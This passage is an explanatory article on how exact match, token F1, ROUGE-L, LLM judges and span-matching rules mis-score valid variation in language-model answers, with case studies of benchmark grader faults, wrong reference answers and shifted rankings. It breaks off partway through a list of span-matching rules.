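# Scoring free-text answers from language models when exact-match and span metrics penalise valid variation

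## What do exact match, precision, recall and F1 measure in a free-text answer?

Many evaluations of language models compare a model's free-text answer with a reference answer, which is one of the answers recorded as correct in the benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Because a benchmark often has thousands of questions, a short program usually makes the comparison, and the most common programs match words. These programs need very little computing power and give the same score every time, but they also penalise valid variation, meaning a difference in wording, length, format or boundaries that leaves the answer correct for the task. If the reference answer is "Paris", a model that writes "The capital is Paris" gets half credit under F1, when "the" is ignored as is common, and no credit under exact match.

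Researchers use these scores to rank models, and often also to label answers as right or wrong when they test systems that monitor models for errors or dangerous behaviour. A fault in the scorer can then distort the evaluation of the monitoring system.

### Reading-comprehension tests

The usual definitions of exact match and token F1 go back to the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, wrote questions about them, and highlighted the smallest segment of the paragraph that answered each question, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every reference answer was a span, a continuous stretch of text, and a system had to pick a span from the same paragraph. It could not paraphrase, convert a unit or add an explanation. Rajpurkar and colleagues counted this as a benefit, since spans are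 easier to evaluate than free-form answers.

SQuAD measured human performance by collecting at least two more answers per question and scoring one crowdworker's answer against the others. Humans reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from non-essential words at the edges of an answer, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and few came from real disagreement. Nearly a quarter of human answers failed exact match even in the setting the metric was meant for, and a chatbot answering freely can word a correct answer in many more ways.

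### Normalisation and exact match

The official SQuAD scoring script first normalises the answer and the reference by converting letters to lower case, deleting punctuation, removing the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing repeated spaces, in that order. Exact match (EM) is then 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. For example, "The Eiffel Tower." matches "eiffel tower", but "The capital is Paris" scores 0 against "paris" because it normalises to "capital is paris".

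The clean-up can give credit to wrong answers and deny it to correct ones. Deleting punctuation turns "1.5" into "15", so the wrong answer 15 gets full credit. Removing articles turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis". Deleting the hyphen in "s-block" produces "sblock", which doesn't match "s block". The script also deletes only basic keyboard punctuation, so it removes the hyphen in "2-6" but not the en dash in "2–6".

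Other papers change the normalisation rules. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2025) turns hyphens into spaces and drops the word "answer". For a multilingual test, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) removes Spanish and Arabic articles and splits Chinese and Japanese text into single characters. It warns that F1 in Chinese and Japanese is not comparable with F1 in the other languages. Two papers that both report "normalised exact match" may therefore have measured slightly different things.

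### Token precision, recall and F1

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. A token here is simply a word that remains after normalisation. Let *n* be the number of words in the model's answer, *m* the number in the reference, and *c* the number they share, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. Then:

- Precision: P = c / n, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference.
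- Recall: R = c / m, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if no word matches.

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives F1 = 2c / (m + n), which is how *CollabFlow* (2026) defines it. F1 does not depend on the order or meaning of the words.

With "Paris" as the reference, the SQuAD rules give these scores:

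| Answer | Correct? | Words after clean-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The capital is Paris | yes | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| not Paris | no | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| London | no | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The denial scores higher than the correct sentence because it is one word shorter. An answer also gets no partial credit if it shares no words with the reference, even when both mean the same thing. "Myocardial infarction" scores 0 against "heart attack", just as "London" does against "Paris".

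Where a question has several references, the script scores the answer against each and keeps the highest result. This helps only if the references include the right alternatives. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) gives an example from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that adds unanswerable questions. The passage mentions a "round trip through all sites in Milan" limited to 10 km, and the three references are excerpts of different lengths from that wording, two with the limit and one without. The answer "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is correct but gets an EM of 0. Its token F1 is 0.40 against the shortest reference, 0.57 against the middle one and 0.53 against the longest, so it receives 0.57, less than "not Paris" gets in the table.

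F1 has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with token F1. Sekharan and colleagues also compute an F1 from counts over the whole dataset, where an answerable question counts as a success only if the answer passes exact match. This F1 gives no credit for partly matching words, and they warn that it is mathematically distinct from the token F1 on the SQuAD leaderboard.

### ROUGE-L and the length penalty

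*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) proposed a family of measures for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. One of them, ROUGE-L, replaces the count of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Recall is LCS / m and precision is LCS / n, where m and n are the numbers of words in the reference and the answer. Combining them with equal weight, as in F1, gives ROUGE-L = 2·LCS / (m + n).

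In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 on ROUGE-L because it shares three of the reference's four words in order, while "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 because only "the gunman" matches in order. Token F1 gives both candidates the same score because they contain the same words. ROUGE-L is never higher than an F1 computed on the same words, but it still gives half credit to a sentence that swaps the killer and the victim.

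Lin built the measure for texts of roughly known length. In the summarisation contests of the time, the organisers set the length of the summaries, and the weighting favoured recall so heavily that only recall counted, so extra words did not lower the score. In question answering, authors commonly use the version that weights precision and recall equally, which lowers the score for extra words.

The size of that cost follows from the formula. Suppose an answer of *n* words contains all *m* words of the reference, in the right order. Then c = LCS = m, recall is 1, and both scores reduce to

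F1 = ROUGE-L = 2m / (m + n).

Every added word lowers the score, whether or not it is true. This matters most when a threshold decides whether an answer counts as correct. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3, and later work used the same threshold to label hallucinations (fluent but false answers). An answer of *n* words that contains the full *m*-word reference scores 2m / (m + n), so it passes only if n < 5.67m. With a one-word reference, a correct five-word answer passes with 0.33, but a correct six-word answer fails with 0.29. A three-word reference allows up to 16 words. Correct answers are therefore most likely to be marked wrong when the reference is a name, year or single number, as is typical in factual question sets.

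"The capital of France is Paris" is right on this border. It fails in Lin's example, which counts "the" as one of six words, but passes once SQuAD's clean-up removes the article. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives "The country is Sweden" a token F1 of 0.40 against "Sweden", whereas the SQuAD script would give 0.50 because it removes "the".

The same paper measured how much verbosity can change a benchmark score by running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, and changing only the prompt that asks for the answer. Average token F1 was 18.7% with one published prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asks for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole 34-point difference to verbosity. That may be slightly too strong, since a new prompt can also change the content of the answers, but it seems unlikely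 that content alone could produce a gap this large in an unchanged model. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) deals with the problem by shortening every system's answers with the same procedure before computing F1.

The same weakness can inflate exact-match scores during training. In *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a method that trains models to answer questions about images by rewarding their most frequent answers. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, 4,131 answers went from failing exact match to passing it. In 72.3% of these, the earlier answer had already contained an accepted reference, and training had only trimmed or reworded it, as when "Tea cups" became "Cups". Exact match rose by 3.36 points, while the share of answers that contained a reference fell by 0.41 points. The rise in exact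 match, taken alone, could therefore be mistaken for an improvement in visual understanding.

### Kinds of valid variation

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) sorts by cause 493 answers that human annotators accepted but exact match rejected. Half (50.3%) expressed the reference's meaning in other words. Another 20.6% were missing from an incomplete reference list for a question with many possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly. A further 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference. About 14% were due to faults in the benchmark, either an ambiguous question or a wrong reference, which a better way of comparing texts would not fix.

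The variation that matters for scoring falls into six kinds. Most of the pairs below come from that collection. The date pair, shortened here to the date alone, comes from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the fraction pair from *PoTRE* (2026), and the last pair from Rajpurkar and colleagues. The scores follow the SQuAD rules and are the same whichever wording is the reference.

| Kind | One wording | Another wording | EM | Token F1 |
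|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | a virtual reality simulator | a virtual reality world | 0 | 0.67 |
| Alias | Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar | B. R. Ambedkar | 0 | 0.33 |
| Extra words | 1995 | Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Level of detail | 1960 | July 4, 1960 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Number and unit format | 1.4 | 7/5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Number and unit format (date) | 8 September 2010 | September 8, 2010 | 0 | 1.00 |
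| Span boundary | monsoon trough | movement of the monsoon trough | 0 | 0.67 |

Token F1 thus fully corrects the score for the date but does not change the score for the fraction. It depends on how many words two correct answers share, which has little to do with how close they are in meaning. In tasks that score the positions of marked spans, evaluators also have to choose a rule for matching two overlapping spans.

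A correct answer can be marked wrong because of its format alone. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on Australian clinical policy, once from memory and once with the relevant clause in front of them, and classes an item as a reasoning failure if the model gets it wrong both times. In an early version, 168 of 3,042 pairs of model and item were classed as reasoning failures. When the authors read the answers, they found that many were right but formatted differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", or "2-6" with an en dash where the key had a hyphen. They gave nine more items an explicit list of options and ran every model again, and the failures fell to 77. Some of that fall may come from the options themselves, since seeing the candidate answers makes the task easier.

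Benchmark authors can list aliases in advance. The scorer for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accepts any listed alias (*Mixture-of-Memories*, 2026). Such lists work for alternative names but do little for answers with extra words, because nobody can list every sentence that might contain a name. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka recommends exact match when the answer has one canonical form, such as the label "positive" or "negative", and advises fixing the normalisation before anyone has seen the model's mistakes.

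### Terms for errors, judges and monitors

A scorer makes a false rejection when it marks a correct answer wrong, and a false acceptance when it marks a wrong answer correct. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose a model gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and the scorer accepts 60 of the correct answers and 2 of the wrong ones. The scorer's sensitivity is 75% and its specificity is 90%. The model's reported accuracy is 62%, although its true accuracy is 80%.

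An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually from a prompt containing the question, the reference and the answer. It can recognise that a heart attack and a myocardial infarction are the same event, but somebody has to decide what it should accept. The judge prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) allows equivalent names, spellings, dates and number formats, and extra details that do not contradict the answer. The one in *Return or Revise?* (2026) also allows aliases and different date formats, but denies credit for broader or narrower answers. If the reference is "1960", the answer "July 4, 1960" should therefore pass under the first prompt and fail under the second. Whether a difference in detail is valid variation depends on what the questioner needed to know, which no scorer can determine from the reference and answer alone.

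A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a grader marks each one as met or not met. For a summary, Raschka suggests criteria such as factual consistency, coverage of the source and keeping to the requested length. Some authors also use the word for a graded scale. Sekharan and colleagues' scale runs from 1.00 for an answer fully equivalent to the reference to 0.00 for an unrelated or contradictory one.

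A monitor is a system that reads a model's output, reasoning or actions and flags problems. It can make two kinds of error: misses, where it fails to flag a real problem, and false alarms, where it flags something harmless. To test a monitor, researchers need a correctness label that marks each output as right or wrong, so they can compare the monitor's warnings with the labels. Precision and recall mean something different for a monitor than they do in answer scoring. Precision is the share of the monitor's warnings that are justified, and recall is the share of real problems that it flags.

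Many monitors and error detectors produce a suspicion score, which is usually summarised by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random faulty output as more suspect than a random sound one. If two faulty outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the faulty output scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is only as reliable as the correctness labels used to identify the faulty outputs.

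Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, for instance a judge and a human, after removing the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two graders each accept 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 on MT-Bench, a benchmark with three possible labels, corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The paper puts chance agreement there at about one third, which would give a kappa of at least 0.70. A kappa near 0.48 would require chance agreement between about 0.6 and 0.7. Raw agreement can therefore overstate how well graders agree, but the size of the correction on MT-Bench is uncertain.

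### Use in 2026

Researchers still routinely score answers by word matching. In November 2026 Sekharan and colleagues reported exact match on SQuAD 2.0 for two large commercial models, 85.21% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 86.66% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B reached 90.94% after fine-tuning, up from 56.88%. Fine-tuning teaches a model when to decline a question and where the benchmark's reference answers tend to begin and end, and both raise its exact-match score. In the same month *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) reported exact match and token F1 on QuAC, a set of conversational questions, because that is the benchmark's standard evaluation. *SpectRAG* (2026), on systems that look up documents before answering, uses the same two formulas and takes the highest score across the reference answers.

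*On the Tip of the Tongue* notes that strict exact match gives lower accuracy than an LLM judge because it rejects correct answers with extra words. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) warns that some references begin with a preposition that a correct answer may omit. It still uses word-based metrics, with a containment score as a check, and does not report judge scores because its judging protocol had marked between 11% and 65% of non-answers as correct, depending on the system under test. *MemDuet* (2026) uses a similar measure to containment, substring exact match, as its main score for open-ended questions. An answer passes if it contains the reference anywhere, so extra words are not penalised. If the reference is "Paris", both "The capital is Paris" and "not Paris" pass.

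## How often do these metrics reject correct answers?

The rate of false rejection can be measured as a share of all rejections or of all correct answers. Suppose a model gives 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and exact match accepts 60 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. It therefore rejects 40 answers, 30 of which (75%) are correct. Those 30 are a third of the model's correct answers, and rejecting them lowers its reported accuracy from 90% to 60%. Some studies publish the share of rejections that are false, and others publish only the scores before and after re-grading.

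### Re-grading by people

A study by Google researchers, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, began by defining when one answer can stand in for another. Given the question and the passage it refers to, a new answer is good in place of the reference if it meets two conditions:

- It contains all the relevant information in the reference, or more.
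- It adds nothing misleading and no excessive padding.

The definition is asymmetric, so swapping the two answers can change the verdict. One SQuAD question asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The reference answer is just "location", and a system answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions", which is better than the reference and deserves full credit. If the long answer were the reference, "location" would fail because it leaves out relevant information. Token F1 is 0.14 whichever answer is the reference.

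Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the question. "Secondary school" is equivalent to "secondary school teachers" only because the question asked what type of teachers were retiring. High overlap doesn't guarantee equivalence. For example, "P is not equal to NP" gets an F1 of 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim.

Bulian and colleagues paired answers that had failed exact match on SQuAD with the reference answers, and collected 23,260 human ratings of 17,655 such pairs. The raters considered 55% of the pairs equivalent, and two raters who saw the same pair agreed 92% of the time. The share of rejected answers that were correct is probably higher than 55%, because an answer could be paired with several references but needs to be equivalent to only one. Token F1 did little to separate equivalent pairs from the rest, as the mix was similar across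 F1 values above zero. Bulian and colleagues therefore warn against reading an F1 of 0.6 as twice as correct as 0.3.

Models that write their own sentences lose much more accuracy to false rejections than those systems, which copied their answers out of a passage. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues collected answers from twelve systems to 301 questions from NQ-open, a set of real Google searches with short reference answers. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had written them, and could use a search engine. They disagreed on 13.6%, which a third person settled. The team then added every accepted answer to the reference list and computed accuracy again, so any increase shown below comes from correct answers that had been rejected. The last column is calculated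 from the two scores.

| System | Exact match (%) | Human grading (%) | Rise in points | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6 | 71.4 | 58.8 | 82% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9 | 75.8 | 41.9 | 55% |
| EMDR², which retrieves passages and writes a short answer | 53.2 | 73.1 | 19.9 | 27% |
| DPR, which copies a span from Wikipedia | 45.9 | 58.8 | 12.9 | 22% |

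The score of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, rose by 58.8 percentage points, which the paper describes as "nearly +60%". This was a relative increase of 467%. The average rise across the twelve systems was about 24 points.

Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the evaluation on CuratedTREC, a twenty-year-old question set whose reference answers are patterns that can match several wordings. Pattern matching and human grading ranked the systems in mostly the same order, but the language models beat the best systems from twenty years earlier only under human grading.

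### Exact match against an LLM judge

An LLM judge's verdict is weaker evidence than a person's, but an LLM can grade far more answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue*, from October 2026, scored 16 open models on 13,635 English questions from three datasets, using both strict exact match and an LLM judge. The exact-match script accepted any listed alias, and the prompt told the models to give only the exact answer and showed them five examples, so the conditions were fairly favourable to exact match. The figures below are averages over the three datasets.

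| Model | Exact match (%) | Judge (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 48.7 | 66.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 43.7 | 59.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 42.4 | 60.2 | 17.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 39.7 | 52.2 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 32.6 | 46.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 32.3 | 52.9 | 20.6 |

For Llama-3.1 70B, the gap between the exact-match score and the judge's score equals about a quarter of the answers that the judge accepted. The gap also varies enough between models to change their ranking. Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 14B score about the same under exact match, but the Qwen model scores almost 7 points higher under the judge.

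A judge that accepts too many answers could produce gaps like these. To check for this, one author hand-labelled 200 answers from a separate multilingual set. The judge disagreed with 14 of the labels, and in 13 of those cases it had rejected a correct answer. If it behaves the same way in English, the true gaps are somewhat larger than the table shows.

Exact match distorts the comparison between languages on the multilingual set, MKQA, which has the same questions in 26 languages, of which the study used seven. On questions whose answers have at least two tokens, the 16 models average 18.3% in English and 2.7% in Chinese under exact match, a ratio of almost seven to one. Under the judge, they average 28.4% and 18.4%, a ratio of about one and a half to one. The judge accepted no wrong answers among the 50 Chinese ones in the hand-labelled sample. Exact match probably penalises Chinese answers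 more because a foreign name has several acceptable Chinese transliterations, in more than one script, and the reference list has only some of them.

Such comparisons can't fully separate wording from knowledge, since a model has usually been trained on much more English than Chinese. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) removed this imbalance in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* by training English and Spanish models from scratch on the same 120 billion tokens of text, machine-translated for the Spanish model. If the translation preserved the facts, the two models should have learned about the same amount.

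With the standard references, translated for the Spanish models, the smallest models (one billion parameters) scored 7.0% exact match on Natural Questions in English and 4.8% in Spanish. Another language model then generated alternative phrasings of each reference. The most useful additions were local forms of names and versions with or without an article. With these references, the scores rose to 9.2% in English and 9.1% in Spanish. On TriviaQA, the gap between the English and Spanish models with eight billion parameters fell from 6.1 points to 2.2, and LLM judges reduced it to below 2 points at every model size.

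The new references may not explain the whole result, because Janeiro and colleagues also changed the prompt in the same run, from no examples to five in the model's own language, and examples show a model what form of answer to give. The result also wasn't uniform. Among the largest models on Natural Questions, the Spanish one was already ahead by 0.6 points, and the correction widened its lead to 0.8.

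### DROP and a line break

The losses so far come from wordings that a script's developers could not anticipate, but audits of public benchmarks have also found clear faults in the scripts. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, added a test called DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In DROP, models read a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate. The great majority scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, including models that did well on everything else.

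Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* (2023) traces one failure step by step. The reference is "10". The model writes "10", leaves a blank line and carries on with an invented passage that begins "Passage: The 2011 census". The script then does the following:

1. It splits the text at separators such as spaces. A line break does not count as one, so "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" stay together as a single piece.
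2. It deletes punctuation, here the colon.
3. It converts every piece that is a number to decimal form. The reference becomes "10.0". The model's piece also contains a word, so the script leaves it alone.
4. It tidies the remaining white space, which at last separates "10" from "passage".

The script now compares "10" with "10.0", finds no match and gives no credit. Any number followed by a line break fails this way against a numeric reference.

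The leaderboard also ended every answer at the first full stop. This cut "12.25" to "12", and no model got any decimal answer right. When the answer was a whole number, the better models copied the layout of the examples in the prompt and went on to write the next question until they reached a full stop. The extra words lowered their F1, and high-quality models with long outputs ranked below weaker ones.

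As a rough fix, Hugging Face cut the stored answers at the first line break, and the DROP scores then tracked the models' other results well. A proper fix would have required rerunning more than half of the examples. The leaderboard's code had followed the official DROP script very closely, so the benchmark needed a new scorer, and Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking until one existed.

### Mathematics answers on the same leaderboard

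Another test on the leaderboard, MATH-Hard, has 1,324 difficult school and university problems. Each solution had to end with a set sentence containing the final answer. The scorer extracted the answer, converted it into a symbolic expression and compared it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of correct answers failing at each of these three stages.

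| Stage | What the model wrote | Why the old scorer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | The set sentence was missing |
| Extraction | 5, in the box that mathematicians often put around a result | It did not recognise the box |
| Translation | 100% | It could not read the percent sign |
| Comparison | k = 1, for the reference 1 | It did not ignore the "k =" |
| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1, 4}, for the reference {1, 4} | It could not combine sets |

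Hugging Face replaced the scorer with Math-Verify, a more tolerant rule-based program, and re-scored all 3,751 submitted models. The average model got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points, but gains varied widely. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because those models usually put their answers in a box. The top 20 in mathematics changed almost completely. On the overall leaderboard, which combines several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

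The post does not compare the new scores with human grading. Some of the new rules are lenient, such as accepting 0.333333 for 1/3, so a few of the added points may come from wrong answers marked correct, but these could hardly explain a tripled score.

### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench asks an AI agent to reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness, so their exact results could not be reproduced. After corrections, the score was 95%.

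Most of the rise in Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score, from 42% to 95%, had nothing to do with grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written in December 2025 by the Princeton team that runs the benchmark, reports that changing the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act on the results, raised the score from 42% to 78%. The team then re-graded eight tasks by hand, accepting the model's answer in each, and dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%. Dropping the task accounts for less than 2 points of that increase, which leaves about 16 points for correct answers that had been rejected.

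The grader allowed for rounding by accepting any value within a 95% prediction interval, which the team calculated from three runs of every task. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, so an answer with fewer decimal places fell outside it.

Nobody had noticed these grading errors because the best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark was new. If a grader rejects one in six correct answers, it lowers the score of an agent that solves 20% of the tasks by about 3 points, and that of an agent that solves 95% by about 16. Strong agents also solve tasks in ways the designers did not foresee, and in several cases Opus 4.5 had used a valid method that the grader was not built to handle.

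The hand-grading covered only Opus 4.5's answers. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists both its automatic score of 77.8% and its corrected score of 95.5%, but the next entry has only an automatic score of 62.2%. The fair comparison is between the automatic scores, which gives Opus 4.5 a lead of 16 points. Using its corrected score would widen the lead to 33 points because the other model's answers were not regraded.

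### Why rankings change

If a scorer accepts no wrong answers, then

reported accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity.

A metric's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, depends on how a model writes. This can change how models rank, whereas equal sensitivity would lower every model's score in the same proportion and preserve their order. In the human re-grading of NQ-open, exact match accepted 78% of DPR's correct answers and 18% of those from InstructGPT prompted without examples. A model that wrote in InstructGPT's style and answered every question correctly would have scored about 18%, far below DPR's 45.9%.

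The two InstructGPT rows in that table use the same underlying model, so they come close to isolating the effect of answer style. Putting 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt raised exact match by 21.3 points, but raised accuracy as judged by human graders by only 4.4 points. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the model learning to answer briefly.

InstructGPT with examples ranked eleventh of twelve systems under exact match and first under human grading. With 301 questions, its 2.7-point lead over the runners-up under human grading is within sampling error, but its 19-point gap behind the leader under exact match is not. Kamalloo and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well each metric's ranking agreed with the human one. Tau was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1.

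How much the ranking of systems changes also depends on the list of reference answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* compared word matching with human grading for five systems on two datasets. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 scored 18.5 points lower with word matching than with human grading, ChatGPT scored only 5.1 points lower, and all five systems changed rank. On TriviaQA, no system scored more than 5 points lower and the ranking stayed the same, probably because TriviaQA has long lists of answer aliases.

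### The case for strict matching

Strict matching is still useful. Anthropic describes graders written as code as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. It recommends them wherever they will do the job, but warns that they are brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Re-scoring 3,751 models on 1,324 problems means grading about five million answers, which a short program can do at almost no cost. Hugging Face could trace the DROP failure through the script line by line to its exact cause, which is rarely possible when a language model does the grading.

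A fixed rule also leaves little to argue about. Nobody has to decide whether one developer's model deserved the benefit of the doubt.

Sometimes the format is part of the task. If another program will read the output and expects the label "positive", then "I'd say it's positive" is a failure. On MATH-Hard, a missing closing sentence showed that a model had not followed the pattern in its prompt. Somebody might want to measure that, but not as mathematical ability. The task also has to state the requirement. Anthropic describes coding tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some of its own tasks asked agents to reach a certain score while the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost credit.

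Strict scores are more dependable for comparing a model with itself when the style of its answers barely changes. The main experiment in *On the Tip of the Tongue* gives the model the first token of the correct answer and lets it finish. This hint raised Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy by 9.5 points under exact match and by 11.0 under the judge. Exact match put accuracy 17.5 points lower than the judge did, but the two differed by only 1.5 points on the effect of the hint.

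### Wrong reference answers

A tolerant scorer does not help if the reference answer is wrong. This mattered little when models were weak, because most of their disagreements with the reference were their own mistakes. For the strongest models in 2026, most disagreements are due to errors in the reference, at least in physics.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that were marked wrong on six benchmarks. For each answer, an expert in the subfield decided whether the error came from the benchmark (a wrong reference answer or a defective question), the grader or the model.

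| Benchmark | Benchmark at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 answers marked wrong were real errors. Grader errors dominate on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use rule-based scorers. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope. The model answered P/(3√6), the reference was √6P/18, and the scorer gave zero although the two expressions are equal.

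On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, 86 of 98 cases were faults in the questions or reference answers rather than the grader. Many such faults are missing assumptions. For example, one CritPt problem asks for the energy of a quantum system without saying which of two standard conventions applies, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A model that uses a different convention from the reference answer is marked wrong even if its physics is correct.

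After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores cover different sets of questions, because the auditors removed defective ones, cutting the total from 202 to 116. The audit may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol, because on four of the benchmarks, including PHYBench, the auditors checked only questions that this model had failed on every attempt, and removed the defective ones. GPT-5.6-Sol then rose from last to first of three models on PHYBench, with 90.2% against 89.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lead that small, on questions chosen this way, is little evidence of which model is better. But the original scorer had put the two models 20 points apart, and a change that large is hard to dismiss.

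*TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of research calculations in theoretical physics, also marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong at first. A second check with the experts who wrote the problems revealed subtle errors in their solutions, and in each of these cases Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution. Astra had one remaining failure in the test's more realistic setting.

Audits that check only rejected answers are biased because they can raise a model's score but never lower it. They can find correct answers that a benchmark marked wrong, but not wrong answers that it marked correct, for example when the model and the reference share a mistake.

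## How should a marked passage be scored when its boundaries differ from the reference?

Some tasks inherently have several equally good references. An information-extraction system marks every person, company or date in a text, and some monitors mark the words in a model's answer that are false. Both output spans, and two careful people often start or end the same span at different words. For example, one marks "University of Michigan" and the other "The University of Michigan". The same output can score 0 or 1 depending on the scorer's rule for whether two such spans match.

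### Strict matching and the double penalty

Under the standard rule, a predicted span is correct only if its start and end are both identical to those of a reference span. If the task also assigns a type, such as "person" or "date", the type has to match as well. The scorer counts true positives (TP, predicted spans with a match), false positives (FP, predicted spans without one) and false negatives (FN, reference spans that no prediction matches), and then calculates

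exact span F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

This is the same harmonic mean as in token F1, but with whole spans as the unit instead of words.

Under strict matching, one shifted boundary counts as two errors, because the prediction becomes a false positive and the unmatched reference span becomes a false negative. Suppose a text has ten reference spans, and a system finds all ten but starts two of them one word early. It has 8 true positives, 2 false positives and 2 false negatives, so its F1 is 0.80. A second system finds the same eight spans and misses the other two. It has no false positives, so its F1 is 0.89. Strict matching therefore ranks the system that missed two spans above the one that found them, and a developer who tunes a system on this score has a reason to suppress uncertain spans.

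### Seven rules for the same pair

The Michigan pair comes from Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*. The annotators had marked "University of Michigan", and the model's answer included "The". Write *r* for the set of character positions in the reference span, *p* for those in the predicted span, and |·| for the number of characters, including spaces. Here |r| = 22, |p| = 26, and the two spans share 22 characters. Besides exact span F1, which is 0, evaluators use these rules:

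- **Character F1** is 2·|r ∩ p| / (|r| + |p|), the harmonic mean of precision and recall over characters. For this pair it is 44/48 = 0.92.
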